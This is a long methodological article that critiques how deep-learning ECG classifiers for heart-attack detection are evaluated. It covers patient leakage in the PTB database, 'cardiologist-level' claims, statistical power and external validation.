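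The effect can be far larger for rare classes. The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database contains 48 recordings in which cardiologists labelled every beat. In *DeepArrhythmia*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested an existing convolutional network on this database. The network's sensitivity for supraventricular ectopic beats (extra beats that start above the ventricles) was 9.7% when the test patients were not in the training data and 90.0% when the beats were divided at random. For fusion beats, in which a normal and a ventricular beat merge, the figures were 0.5% and 87.5%. Only 2.5% of the beats in the database are supraventricular ectopic beats and 0.7% are fusion beats, so a network has few patients from whom to learn what these beats have in common.

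### Recognising the patient instead of the disease

ECGs differ from person to person. The position of the heart, the shape of the chest and the placement of the electrodes all affect the trace, while successive beats from one person look much alike. Engineers have even built systems that identify people by their ECG, and Fu and colleagues cite one that uses a recurrent network. In the PTB database every patient has a single diagnosis. A network that can match a test beat to a patient in the training set can therefore output that patient's diagnosis without using any sign of infarction. (In the MIT-BIH database the labels belong to beats, so recognising the person is not enough. But one patient's abnormal beats also resemble each other, and the network can match a test beat to those.)

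Martin and colleagues tested the effect of patient overlap on the PTB data, using the usual 148 infarction patients and 52 controls. They trained a network that classifies single beats from lead II, with beat-wise, record-wise and patient-wise splits, and tracked its test scores during training. With the beat-wise split, the test score kept rising along with the training score. With the patient-wise split, it levelled off after 20 to 25 passes through the data, while the training score rose into the high nineties. The record-wise test score also fell behind the beat-wise one, but later in training. Martin and colleagues infer that the network first learned signs of disease and then began to memorise patients.

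Martin and colleagues then gave every patient a random label, "infarction" or "healthy", and retrained the network with a beat-wise split. Because the labels had nothing to do with disease, a network that relied only on signs of disease should have scored about 50%. With enough training, the network scored higher, which it could do only by matching beats to patients. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks learned random labels for their training examples. Martin and colleagues' result goes further because they tested the network on beats it had not trained on.

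This shows that a network can recognise patients, though it might not do so when real signs of disease are available. A rough calculation with Fu and colleagues' scores suggests that it does. Suppose the network recognises the patient in a share r of the test beats and outputs the right label for them, and that it classifies the rest as accurately as beats from new patients. Then

beat-wise accuracy = r + (1 − r) × patient-wise accuracy

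For both detection and location, r is 98%. The model is crude and ignores the other differences between the two splits, so the close agreement may be partly chance. But it explains how the network could do almost equally well on an easy task and a hard one, because the difficulty of the medical question no longer matters once the network has recognised the patient.

With no patient in both the training and test sets, Martin and colleagues' network had an accuracy of 89.6%, a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 80.8%. These figures may still be slightly too high. The team kept the version of the network from the best point in training and mentions no separate validation set, so it may have chosen that point by the test score. The figures above are for the point with the highest Youden's J. At the point with the highest accuracy, 91.4%, specificity was only 69.3%.

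### Ready-made beat files

Researchers who start from ready-made beats may be unable to avoid patient overlap. Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh (2018), in *ECG Heartbeat Classification*, cut lead II of the PTB records into single beats, and many people now use a version of these beats from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle. Kachuee and colleagues first trained a network to classify arrhythmias in the MIT-BIH database, then kept its earlier layers fixed and trained two final layers to separate PTB infarction beats from healthy ones. They reported 95.9% accuracy, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing.

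They do not mention keeping the training and test patients separate. Freezing the earlier layers would not have prevented the model from recognizing patients, because those layers encode the shape of a beat, which also distinguishes one patient from another.

It is unclear whether the Kaggle files include patient numbers. KNIME (2023), a data-analysis software company that hosts an exercise based on the files, describes beats labelled 0 for normal or 1 for abnormal and mentions no patient numbers. If there are none, users of the files cannot make a patient-wise split. They can, however, return to the original database, Bousseljot's collection, which has a separate folder for each patient, and cut the beats again, recording which patient each came from.

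When recordings have no patient numbers, researchers can look for near-duplicates. In *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, Altman (2026) did this for a rare condition in which an extra electrical pathway activates the ventricles early. One of the two data collections had no patient numbers. Altman compared all 142 recordings of the condition with one another and found no pair similar enough to suggest that the same patient was in both the training and test sets. Altman notes that this check could miss two recordings of the same patient made years apart.

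### A score of 99.98% on new patients

*A Multi-Domain Feature Fusion CNN for Myocardial Infarction Detection and Localization* reports near-perfect accuracy on a patient-wise split, with 70% of the patients in the training set and 30% in the test set. The network, MFF-CNN, takes a beat from all twelve leads and two images computed from lead II. One image shows the frequencies in the beat, and the other shows how those frequencies change over the course of the beat. The researchers also tested each of the three inputs alone.

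| Input | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-lead signal | 80.06% | 88.53% | 56.66% |
| Frequency image | 73.18% | 91.59% | 22.31% |
| Time-frequency image | 79.19% | 90.00% | 49.35% |
| All three | 99.98% | 100% | 99.95% |

These figures imply that about 73% of the test beats came from infarction patients, so using the frequency image alone was no better than always answering "infarction".

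Combining weak classifiers often helps, but it rarely raises accuracy from 80% to 99.98%. The images add no new measurements, since lead II is already part of the first input. If the three single-input networks made their mistakes independently, and a beat counted as correct whenever at least one of them classified it correctly, about 1.1% of the beats would still be wrong, which is more than 50 times the reported error rate. A network trained on all three inputs together could do better than this, because it can use combinations of features that no single-input network has, but the size of the improvement still needs an explanation.

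The split may not have fully separated the patients. By the paper's count, the PTB database has only one patient with an antero-septo-lateral infarction, which affects the front and side walls and the wall between the ventricles. The paper's list of infarction types from PTB-XL does not include it. Yet the location results for new patients show a sensitivity of 100% for this type. That result required such a patient in the test set, and the network could hardly have learned to identify this type without one in the training set. Unless the researchers had another source of such patients, the same person was in both sets.

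The data source may also have given away some of the labels. Because several infarction types have only one patient in the PTB database, the team added patients from PTB-XL. If it added only infarction patients, as this reason suggests, any trace of PTB-XL in a signal would mark the beat as an infarction. Such traces can be strong. Altman trained a classifier to tell whether an ECG came from PTB-XL or from a Chinese collection, using only recordings without the condition under study, and got an area under the ROC curve of 0.949. PTB-XL and the PTB database differ too. According to Wagner and colleagues, PTB-XL has 500 samples per second, half as many as the PTB database. The MFF-CNN team resampled the signals to a common rate, but resampling cannot restore the highest frequencies. (Its noise filter may have removed them from both sets.)

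The source is unlikely to explain the whole score, because it could help only with the added patients, and the network also separated PTB infarction patients from PTB controls almost perfectly. The team had no validation set, so it may also have chosen the network's settings by the test score, although that alone would rarely produce such a large jump.

The team also trained the network on PTB data and tested it on PTB-XL. Sensitivity was again 100%, but specificity fell from 99.95% to 74.93%, so the network flagged about a quarter of the healthy beats.

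### What a patient-wise split leaves in place

A correct patient-wise split stops a network from scoring well by recognising individuals. The network can still exploit systematic differences between the infarction and control groups, which appear in both the training and test sets. All the patients also still come from one clinic, and *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) notes that scores from a single clinic tend to overstate accuracy for patients from elsewhere.

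Strodthoff and Strodthoff selected 127 infarction patients and 52 controls, whose median ages were 61 and 38 respectively. The proportion of men was similar, at 72% and 75%. ECGs change with age, so a network may partly be separating older people from younger ones. If ages in each group follow a normal distribution with the reported spread, a rule using age alone that labels everyone over 50 an infarction patient would have a sensitivity of about 82% and a specificity of about 74%. The area under the ROC curve for age would be about 0.85.

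Networks trained on these data also appear to respond to the infarction itself. Strodthoff and Strodthoff calculated which parts of each trace pushed their network's output towards "infarction", and ST elevation stood out regardless of the fold or random initialization. However, they judged this by eye from typical examples, and some of the highlighted parts had no clear medical meaning.

The sensitivity figures are perhaps better evidence that the network used signs of infarction and not just age. It detected 98.0% of infarctions in the front of the heart and 89.4% of those in the lower and back regions, with nearly the same specificity. The front wall lies close to the chest electrodes, so a network that uses signs of infarction should do better there. A network that used only age would not be expected to, unless the patients with front-wall infarctions were also older.

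Neither finding shows how much of the score depends on age. Comparing infarction patients with controls of the same age would test this directly, but the database has too few older controls. By the same approximation as above, only about nine of the 52 controls are over 55.

Another problem is that the recordings were often made days after the infarction. Among the infarction records with the necessary details, Strodthoff and Strodthoff found that the median recording came 8 days after the infarction, and that 37% came after a procedure to treat it. They call the usual practice of including all these records "questionable for an acute infarction detection problem". They kept only each patient's first infarction record, which lowered the median to 2 days and the share recorded after treatment to 14% (18% if we exclude the 28 of 127 patients whose treatment status is unknown). Even 2 days is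 late for a test meant to help doctors in the first hours.

Recordings made long after an infarction can be easier to classify if Q waves have formed, or harder if the signs have faded. Martin and colleagues' network flagged only 11 of 142 beats from a patient recorded 396 days after a front-wall infarction. Scores that mix early and late recordings therefore do not measure how well a network would detect an infarction in progress.

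Martin and colleagues also ran their trained networks on records from people with other heart diseases, whom the usual PTB task leaves out. In the table, a record counts as flagged if the networks labelled at least half its beats as infarction.

| Diagnosis | Records | Flagged as infarction |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomyopathy or heart failure | 20 | 18 |
| Bundle branch block | 17 | 12 |
| Dysrhythmia | 16 | 15 |
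| Myocardial hypertrophy | 7 | 6 |
| Valvular heart disease | 6 | 6 |
| Myocarditis | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 70 | 60 |

Martin and colleagues suggest that the network may be detecting life-threatening heart conditions in general, and they call for larger studies. That could be useful for screening, but it is a problem for diagnosing infarction. The network classified only 10 of 70 records from people with other heart diseases as free of infarction. Its specificity of 80.8% applies to healthy volunteers, whom emergency doctors rarely need help to distinguish from heart attack patients. Some of the people with other heart diseases may also have had an old infarction or narrowed arteries, so not every flag is necessarily a false alarm.

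### What a positive result means in another population

Even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same everywhere, the meaning of a positive result would depend on how common infarction is. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

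Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the condition. In the usual PTB task it is 74%, far higher than among people who come to an emergency department with chest pain. The next table applies Strodthoff and Strodthoff's sensitivity of 93.3% and specificity of 89.7% to two groups of 1,000 people, one with the PTB prevalence of 74% and one with 5%.

| | 74% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
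| People with infarction | 740 | 50 |
| Infarctions flagged | 690 | 47 |
| Infarctions missed | 50 | 3 |
| People without infarction flagged | 27 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 96% | 32% |
| Share of cleared people without infarction | 82% | 99.6% |

At the PTB prevalence, nearly every positive result is correct, but at 5% prevalence, two out of three positives from the same network are false alarms. A negative result is more reassuring at 5%, but partly because 95% of the people had no infarction to begin with.

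The 32% is also very uncertain because it depends heavily on specificity, which was estimated from only 52 controls. The approximate confidence interval for specificity runs from 78% to 95%, and at 5% prevalence the positive predictive value would be 18% at the low end and 50% at the high end.

In practice, specificity would probably change along with prevalence, because most people who come to hospital with chest pain are not healthy volunteers. Suppose a fifth of those without an infarction had one of the other heart diseases in the PTB database, and the network correctly ruled out infarction in only 10 in 70 of them, as Martin and colleagues' network did. Overall specificity would fall from 89.7% to about 75%, and the positive predictive value at 5% prevalence would fall from 32% to 16%. Strodthoff and Strodthoff's network uses all twelve leads and might handle such patients better, but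 the usual PTB task does not test this.

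## Comparisons with cardiologists

Calling a program "cardiologist-level" compares it with cardiologists, so someone has to measure both. Gupta and colleagues measured only the program. They use the phrase, or something close to it, in their title, abstract, introduction and conclusion, but cite no cardiologist's score. The 14 earlier results in their comparison table all come from computer programs.

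### How accurately doctors read ECGs

There is no single human score for ECG reading to compare a classifier with. In 2020 Cook, Oh and Pusic pooled 78 studies of ECG reading with more than 10,000 participants. According to a summary by NEJM Journal Watch, average accuracy was 42% among medical students, 56% among residents (doctors in specialist training), 69% among practising physicians and 75% among cardiologists and cardiology fellows. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* notes that the results ranged from 4% to 95%.

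Cardiologists' 75% accuracy on ECG exams is not comparable with a classifier's accuracy on the PTB task, because an exam can ask about many different diagnoses, while the PTB task offers only two answers. A program that labels every PTB record an infarction is right 82% of the time, so "cardiologist-level" would mean very little there if 75% were the standard. The exams were also crude. JournalFeed's *How Accurate Is Your ECG Interpretation?* points out that most were improvised and had only about ten questions, and that the "correct" answers usually came from expert consensus. On ten questions, a doctor with a true accuracy of 75% has a 22% chance of getting six or fewer right.

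Doctors also disagree with one another outside exams. In *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians*, senior emergency physicians read 905 ECGs during their normal work, and cardiologists then read the same ECGs. Their findings on major abnormalities matched in 66% of cases. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, a study of a network for children's ECGs, three physicians initially gave the same reading for 222 of 310 tracings. How well a network matches a cardiologist could therefore depend on which cardiologist it is compared with.

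### Eight cardiologists and a different set of patients

Strodthoff and Strodthoff compared their PTB network with scores from eight cardiologists. The scores came from a study published 27 years earlier, *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreulima and colleagues, 1991). The table shows the results by infarct location. "Inferior" includes infarctions at the back of the heart.

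| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior infarction, cardiologists | 87.4% | 98.3% | 0.857 |
| Anterior infarction, network | 98.0% | 89.7% | 0.877 |
| Inferior infarction, cardiologists | 74.9% | 98.9% | 0.738 |
| Inferior infarction, network | 89.4% | 89.6% | 0.789 |

The network has the higher J for both locations, and Strodthoff and Strodthoff conclude that it performs at least at human level. But the two sides make different errors. For anterior infarction, the network missed 2% of cases and the cardiologists 12.6%, while the network's false alarm rate was 10.3% and theirs was 1.7%, about a sixth as high. (The real gap is probably smaller. The network's rate covers false alarms for any infarction, whereas the cardiologists' 1.7% seems to cover only false anterior ones. Adding their 1.1% for inferior infarction gives at most about 2.8%, which would still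 leave the network with three to four times as many.)

Whether the network's balance of errors is better depends on who is being tested. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 people have an anterior infarction. At the rates in the table, the network would find 49 of them and raise 98 false alarms, while the cardiologists would find 44 and raise 16. The network would therefore raise about 16 extra false alarms for each additional infarction it found. This is an improvement as measured by J, because at this prevalence J gives one missed infarction the same weight as 19 false alarms. That weighting may be reasonable for a first check that a doctor then reviews, but not for deciding whom to send for an urgent procedure.

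The differences in J are also small compared with their uncertainty. Based on the number of patients in each study, the network's advantage is roughly 0.02 ± 0.10 for anterior infarction and 0.05 ± 0.12 for inferior infarction. Strodthoff and Strodthoff's table includes two exceptions to their claim that the network scores higher "irrespective of the training procedure". When they trained it to tell anterior, inferior and healthy cases apart, its J for anterior infarction was 0.846, below the cardiologists' 0.857. When they trained it only on inferior infarctions and healthy controls, its J was 0.689, against the cardiologists' 0.738.

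The cardiologists also had a harder task. Willems and colleagues asked them to choose among several diagnoses for 1,220 cases: 382 controls, 291 people with hypertrophy (enlarged heart muscle), 516 with one or more infarctions and 31 with both conditions. Kors's doctoral thesis, *Expert Knowledge for Computerized ECG Interpretation* (1992), used the same cases and describes the project's scoring rules. The cardiologists could list more than one diagnosis and mark each as definite, probable or possible, but only the most certain one counted. A cardiologist who wrote "probable hypertrophy, possible infarction" for a patient with an infarction would therefore have been scored as missing it. The network had only two possible outputs, and its data included no patients whose main diagnosis was hypertrophy.

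In another respect, the comparison put the network at a disadvantage, because Strodthoff and Strodthoff used the eight cardiologists' combined result, which was better than a typical individual's. Willems and colleagues report median sensitivities of 84.9% for anterior and 71.7% for inferior infarction. According to Kors, the project merged the readings by counting "definite" as three points, "probable" as two and "possible" as one, then averaging the points for each diagnosis over all readers. The merged reading did better than any single reader, partly because a confident correct answer can outweigh a hesitant wrong one.

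Strodthoff and Strodthoff acknowledge most of this: the comparison depends on the choice of metric, and the two studies used different data and grouped infarctions differently. They say that a claim of superhuman performance would need more thorough work. The claim of human-level performance needs it too, because the same differences could hide a deficit as easily as an advantage. Their abstract states without qualification that the method "reaches the performance level of human cardiologists".

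### Studies in which both read the same recordings

Researchers were already using the phrase "cardiologist-level" for ECG networks before the PTB papers adopted it. In *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Rajpurkar, Hannun and colleagues (2017) reported that a network outperformed board-certified cardiologists at identifying abnormal heart rhythms from a wearable single-lead monitor. Hannun, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) followed with a fuller study, *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection and Classification in Ambulatory Electrocardiograms*. This was a proper reader study, in which the network and the doctors interpreted the same recordings and the researchers scored both against the same reference standard.

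Hannun and colleagues trained the network on recordings from 53,549 patients and tested it on 328 thirty-second recordings, each from a different patient. Nine cardiologists took part, in three committees of three. Each committee agreed on the correct labels for a third of the recordings, and the six cardiologists outside that committee read them individually. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity (S) with positive predictive value (P):

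F1 = 2 × P × S / (P + S)

Averaged over the twelve labels (eleven rhythm types and "noise"), the network scored 0.837 and the individual cardiologists 0.780.

The paper gives no confidence interval for either average. It does give intervals for the area under the ROC curve, calculated first with each recording counted once and then with 23 short stretches of each recording counted separately, which gives 7,544 cases. For atrial fibrillation and flutter, the first interval runs from 0.932 to 0.998 and the second from 0.966 to 0.980. The first is more credible, because the second is narrower by a factor of 4.7, very close to the square root of 23, which is what treating all 23 stretches as independent patients would produce.

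The samples are much smaller for individual rhythms. For ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, the network's sensitivity was 94.1% and the cardiologists' average was 78.4%. These percentages match 16 of 17 patients for the network and 80 of 102 readings for the cardiologists (six doctors reading 17 recordings each), so the test set probably contained 17 patients with this rhythm. The Wilson interval for 16 of 17 runs from 73% to 99%, which includes the cardiologists' 78.4%.

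The network's F1 for ventricular tachycardia was lower than the doctors', 0.681 against 0.769, because it raised more false alarms. Hannun and colleagues reviewed those false alarms and found seven in which the heart rate reached the threshold for ventricular tachycardia. Relabelling the seven raised the network's F1 to 0.82. The committees may well have been wrong about them, but correcting labels only where the network disagreed with them could only raise its score. The paper describes no similar search for cases in which the committee had wrongly marked a doctor's answer as an error.

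Hannun and colleagues also set the network's specificity equal to the doctors' average and compared sensitivities. This avoids the problem in the PTB comparison, where one side missed fewer infarctions and the other raised fewer false alarms. The network had higher sensitivity on all twelve labels, including atrial fibrillation and flutter, where it reached 86.1%, against 71.0% for the doctors.

But averaging the doctors' results accounts for some of this gap. Of two equally skilled doctors, one who is cautious about raising alarms might have a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 98%, while one who is quick to raise them might have 91% and 80%. Their averages are about 74% and 89%. If both doctors lie on the same ROC curve of the usual bell-curve type, a network with exactly their skill would have a sensitivity of about 83% at a specificity of 89%. It would appear to beat the "average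 cardiologist" by almost ten points of sensitivity without being better than either doctor. It is therefore useful that Hannun and colleagues also plotted the individual doctors' results against the network's curve.

In *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) used the twelve-lead ECG and a larger test set of 827 patients, which three cardiologists had labelled. They state that their network outperformed "cardiology resident medical doctors", who were still in training, on six types of abnormality. People often cite this work incorrectly as another case of a network outperforming cardiologists.

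Each abnormality was uncommon, even in a test set of this size. Only 28 of the 827 patients had first-degree atrioventricular block, a delay in the signal between the upper and lower chambers. Even if a reader found all 28, the exact 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would start at 88%. Estimates of specificity were much more precise because 799 patients did not have the condition. The network wrongly flagged 4 of them, the cardiology residents 2 and the emergency residents 13.

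### What a valid comparison needs

The classifier and the cardiologists should read the same patients' ECGs, because otherwise one side could score higher just by having easier cases. Using the same patients also makes the comparison more precise. Both sides will find an obvious infarction and miss one that leaves no trace on the ECG, so these patients don't help to show which side is better. Only patients whom exactly one side classifies correctly affect the difference in scores, which removes the random variation from the others. Some recent infarction studies use this design. For example, the European Society of Cardiology describes one in which a program and hospital clinicians assessed the same 1,490 patients.

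The reference standard should not come from the readers or from colleagues reading the same tracings. Kors distinguishes abnormalities that other evidence can confirm, such as infarction and hypertrophy, from those that the ECG itself defines, such as rhythm disorders. For rhythm disorders, a committee of cardiologists is about the best reference available, so Hannun and colleagues' choice was reasonable. A committee would be a poor reference for infarction, because if it sees only the ECG, it will label a patient healthy when the infarction doesn't show on the tracing, and a program that misses the same infarction will count as correct.

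Kors measured how much this matters by scoring one computer program, MEANS, on 1,220 cases against two references. One was clinical evidence, such as enzyme levels and heart ultrasound, and the other was the cardiologists' combined reading.

| | Against clinical evidence | Against merged cardiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for infarction | 67.2% | 79.7% |
| Total accuracy | 69.8% | 80.3% |

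The program's sensitivity for infarction rose by 12.5 points without any change to its output. There were 503 people with no structural abnormality by the merged reading, but only 382 by the clinical evidence. Willems and colleagues used the clinical evidence, and the project kept the answers secret at its coordinating centre so that nobody could tune a program to them. In these respects their study was stricter than most later work on the PTB database, whose labels anyone can download. Angiography, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries, can provide an independent reference for a blocked artery. Powerful Medical's *Independent evaluation of an AI guided pathway for acute coronary occlusion* describes its use in 495 cases in which emergency physicians had called in the team that reopens arteries.

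The comparison also depends on what information the doctors are given. In an emergency department, a doctor knows the patient's age and symptoms and may have an earlier ECG to compare. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites studies in which a clinical history affected how accurately doctors read ECGs. Withholding the history is fair when testing whether the classifier or the doctor reads tracings better, but it gives little evidence about which diagnoses patients better, which is what most readers will take "cardiologist-level" to mean. Researchers can test both by having each doctor read every ECG twice, first without the history and then with it.

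Researchers also need enough readers. If sensitivity varies among cardiologists with an SD of 8 points, the 95% interval for the average cardiologist is at least ±8.4 points with six readers and at least ±3.7 with 20, no matter how many patients' ECGs they read. A study with a single cardiologist can compare a program only with that person. The readers should also represent the doctors named in the claim. Eight of the nine readers in Hannun and colleagues' study were specialists in heart rhythm, which made the comparison more demanding than one with general cardiologists would have been.

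### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Some papers claim that a classifier performs as well as cardiologists because a statistical test found no significant difference between them. In a small sample, such a test can miss a very large difference.

In a hypothetical PTB test fold with 15 infarction patients, a cardiologist finds 14 and the network finds 11, missing the same patient as the cardiologist and three others. The network's sensitivity is 73%, against the cardiologist's 93%. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, uses only the three patients on whom they disagree. If the two were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same one 25% of the time. The difference is therefore not statistically significant, even though the network missed four times as many infarctions. A rough 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from the network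 being 40 percentage points worse to its being equally good.

For the difference to be significant at the 5% level here, the network would have to miss at least six infarctions that the cardiologist found, and find none that the cardiologist missed. Suppose the network's true sensitivity is 80% and the cardiologist's is 95%, and the network misses every infarction that the cardiologist misses. A test on 15 patients would then detect the difference less than 2% of the time, so more than 98% of such studies could truthfully report finding no significant difference.

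In a non-inferiority study, researchers must show that the program is not much worse than the doctors, rather than presume so unless the data show otherwise. Before collecting results, they set a margin, the largest deficit they would accept. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference between program and doctors, and claim non-inferiority only if the interval excludes a deficit as large as the margin. With a 5-point margin for sensitivity, for instance, the interval must rule out the program missing 5 or more extra infarctions per 100 compared with the doctors. A small sample gives a wide interval, which makes non-inferiority harder to show. The margin should reflect how much harm the extra errors would do. If researchers choose it after seeing the interval, they can always find one that the program meets.

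The number of patients needed depends on the margin and on how often exactly one side is right. If the program and the doctor are in fact equally good, a study has a 90% chance of success with about

n = 10.5 × share of patients on whom they disagree / margin²

The 10.5 comes from the 95% interval and the 90% chance of success. For sensitivity, n is the number of patients with infarction, and for specificity it is the number without it.

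| Margin | Disagreement on 10% of patients | Disagreement on 20% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 105 | 210 |
| 5 points | 420 | 840 |
| 2 points | 2,630 | 5,250 |

These figures apply to a comparison with one doctor or one fixed panel. A claim about cardiologists in general needs more patients, more readers or both. With 10% disagreement, the PTB database's 148 infarction patients would support a margin of about 8 points in sensitivity, and its 52 controls a margin of about 14 points in specificity. Few hospitals would accept a program that might falsely flag 14 more healthy people in every 100 than a cardiologist does.

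Sensitivity and specificity each need their own margin, because a gain in one can offset a loss in the other in a combined score. For example, if the two groups of patients in Strodthoff and Strodthoff's anterior infarction result had been comparable, the network's sensitivity would have been 10.6 points higher than the cardiologists' (rough interval 4 to 17 points higher) and would have met any margin. Its specificity would have been 8.6 points lower (interval from 17 points lower to almost no difference) and would have failed any margin below 17 points.

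## Tests on larger databases and at other hospitals

The PTB database has only 52 healthy controls, too few to measure specificity precisely. Databases with tens of times as many patients are now public. Scores for detecting infarction on them are more precise, and well below the near-perfect scores common on PTB. Scores usually fall again when researchers test a finished model at a hospital that supplied no training data.

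### PTB-XL

PTB-XL holds 21,799 ten-second records from 18,869 patients. Older papers give 21,837 and 18,885, the counts for an earlier release. According to *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals*, the records were made on commercial Schiller machines from 1989 to 1996, whereas the PTB recorder was a prototype.

PTB and PTB-XL are separate databases, but their similar names have misled several researchers. *Application of artificial intelligence techniques for automated detection of myocardial infarction* (2021), a review, places the PTB database's 148 infarction patients and 52 controls in PTB-XL, and *Automated Detection of Myocardial Infarction and Heart Conduction Disorders* describes PTB-XL as an updated version of the PTB database.

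Wagner and colleagues divided PTB-XL into ten folds, with all of a patient's records in the same fold. By convention, researchers train on folds 1 to 8, validate on fold 9 and test on fold 10, so different teams' scores come from the same patients. Fold 10 has 550 infarction records and 963 healthy ones, whereas a PTB test fold has about 15 infarction patients and 5 healthy controls.

The PTB labels also come from the reason for admission, whereas the PTB-XL labels come from reading the ECG. A PTB-XL score therefore measures agreement with ECG readers, which Kors's comparison showed can be well above agreement with clinical evidence. Human readers have not confirmed all the PTB-XL labels. *xGNN4MI*, a 2026 infarction study, kept only the human-validated records, which left 15,895.

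### Infarction scores on PTB-XL

Aydın, Usta and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Only Transportability of Engineered ECG Features for Healthy-Versus-Myocardial Infarction Classification*, tested five conventional classifiers on eleven sets of ECG measurements, such as wave durations and ST-segment slopes. The best combination of classifier and measurements on PTB-XL had a sensitivity of 84.2%, a specificity of 95.3% and an area under the ROC curve of 0.965. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 89.8% (95% interval 87.7% to 91.6%), compared with 50% for random guessing. On a single PTB test fold, the same result would have an interval about 26 points wide instead of 4.

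Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini (2026), in *RAG-TRACE*, set a harder task by comparing infarction with everything else, including other abnormalities. Their classifier, a set of decision trees, reached an area under the curve of 0.940 on 2,157 test records. They report no confidence interval, but a standard approximation based on 550 infarction records gives roughly 0.926 to 0.954.

*Time-frequency transformation integrated with a lightweight convolutional neural network* (Sheth, Upreti and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher figure, 96% accuracy on PTB-XL from five-fold cross-validation. The researchers ran the cross-validation on a network they had already trained on PTB-XL, so it had probably processed many of the test records before, a form of leakage that a large database does not prevent. The results support this explanation. As the earlier training increased from 10 to 20 to 60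 passes, the cross-validated accuracy rose from 88% to 92% to 96%, while the same design's accuracy on an ordinary held-out test set fell from 86% to 83% and stayed there.

### Rare labels and an untrained network

Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined how researchers evaluate a newer kind of ECG model, which is first trained on a very large dataset without targeting a particular diagnosis and then reused for many tasks. Of the 28 methods surveyed, 23 had results on PTB-XL. Twelve of the 28 papers (43%) gave no confidence intervals for their main results, and ten did not report performance on individual diagnoses.

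Most of the papers summarised their results as an average area under the ROC curve, in which rare diagnoses count as much as common ones. Although PTB-XL is a large database, thirteen of its labels have fewer than ten cases in the test fold. For non-specific ST elevation, which has three cases, one method had an area of 0.56, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.91. That interval is consistent with anything from a very good detector to one that nearly always ranks patients with the finding below those without it.

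Another label has only one case, yet its intervals look precise, for example 0.96 to 0.98. Berger and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing records from the test set at random, allowing repeats, and scoring each sample. Every sample that can be scored contains the same positive record, so the interval reflects only variation among the negative records and can't show how the model would rank another patient with that diagnosis.

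Berger and colleagues then removed the four labels with fewer than ten test cases from one group of 19. MERL had led with an average area of 0.853, but after the removal KED led with 0.862. The intervals overlapped heavily both times, so neither lead was secure.

Berger and colleagues also compared five published networks, already trained on about 800,000 ECGs from another collection, with an untrained network whose internal values stayed random. For each network, they trained only a simple logistic regression on its output. The table gives areas under the ROC curve for infarctions in PTB-XL, with 95% intervals.

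| Network | Inferior infarction | Anterior infarction |
|---|---|---|
| D-BETA | 0.897 (0.880 to 0.914) | 0.956 (0.943 to 0.967) |
| KED | 0.881 (0.862 to 0.899) | 0.951 (0.939 to 0.962) |
| Untrained | 0.864 (0.840 to 0.884) | 0.894 (0.874 to 0.915) |
| MERL | 0.843 (0.819 to 0.864) | 0.959 (0.949 to 0.969) |
| HeartLang | 0.750 (0.721 to 0.776) | 0.876 (0.857 to 0.895) |
| CLOCS | 0.674 (0.644 to 0.702) | 0.857 (0.832 to 0.883) |

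The untrained network came third for inferior infarction and fourth for anterior infarction. Berger and colleagues suggest that the relevant signal is so plain that random filters do not destroy it. Another 18 untrained networks of the same general type scored similarly on average, so the result did not depend on one random start. Untrained networks of a second type did clearly worse. The published networks might score higher if researchers adjusted all their layers for each task. Even so, reporting an area of 0.86 for inferior infarction does not show that a paper's training method contributed anything.

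Berger and colleagues mention three preprints from 2025 with the similar aim of bringing evaluation into a shared open-source framework. One is *Benchmarking ECG foundational models: A reality check across clinical tasks* by Al-Masud, Alcaraz and Strodthoff. None of the three follows every practice that Berger and colleagues recommend.

### At a hospital that supplied no training data

Most AI ECG studies still lack external validation. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for acute myocardial infarction detection* found it in only 33 of 88 studies.

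Aydın and colleagues ran such a test in both directions between PTB-XL and data from a heart hospital in Trabzon, Turkey. The Turkish data were 1,749 usable records from 1,434 patients with chest pain. Two cardiologists had labelled 199 of the records as infarction and the rest as healthy. In the transfer tests, the team chose the model settings and the threshold using only data from the dataset the model was trained on.

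| Trained on | Tested on | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | PTB-XL | 84.2% | 95.3% | 89.8% (87.7% to 91.6%) |
| Trabzon | Trabzon | 72.4% | 82.7% | 77.5% (73.4% to 81.0%) |
| PTB-XL | Trabzon | 55.3% | 71.0% | 63.2% (58.8% to 67.3%) |
| Trabzon | PTB-XL | 16.4% | 99.6% | 58.0% (56.3% to 59.9%) |

Each row shows the best of 55 combinations of measurements and classifier, picked by test score. Picking them this way inflates the results, and the transfer scores are still poor. The PTB-XL model flagged 448 of the Turkish records, and only 88 of those showed an infarction.

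The second row helps to explain the loss. Balanced accuracy fell by 26.6 points between PTB-XL and Trabzon, but a model trained in Trabzon also scored 12.3 points below the PTB-XL score. So nearly half of the fall may reflect a harder set of patients, and the other 14.3 points may reflect the move between hospitals. The move could account for more, because the Trabzon model had few infarctions to learn from and might have done better with more.

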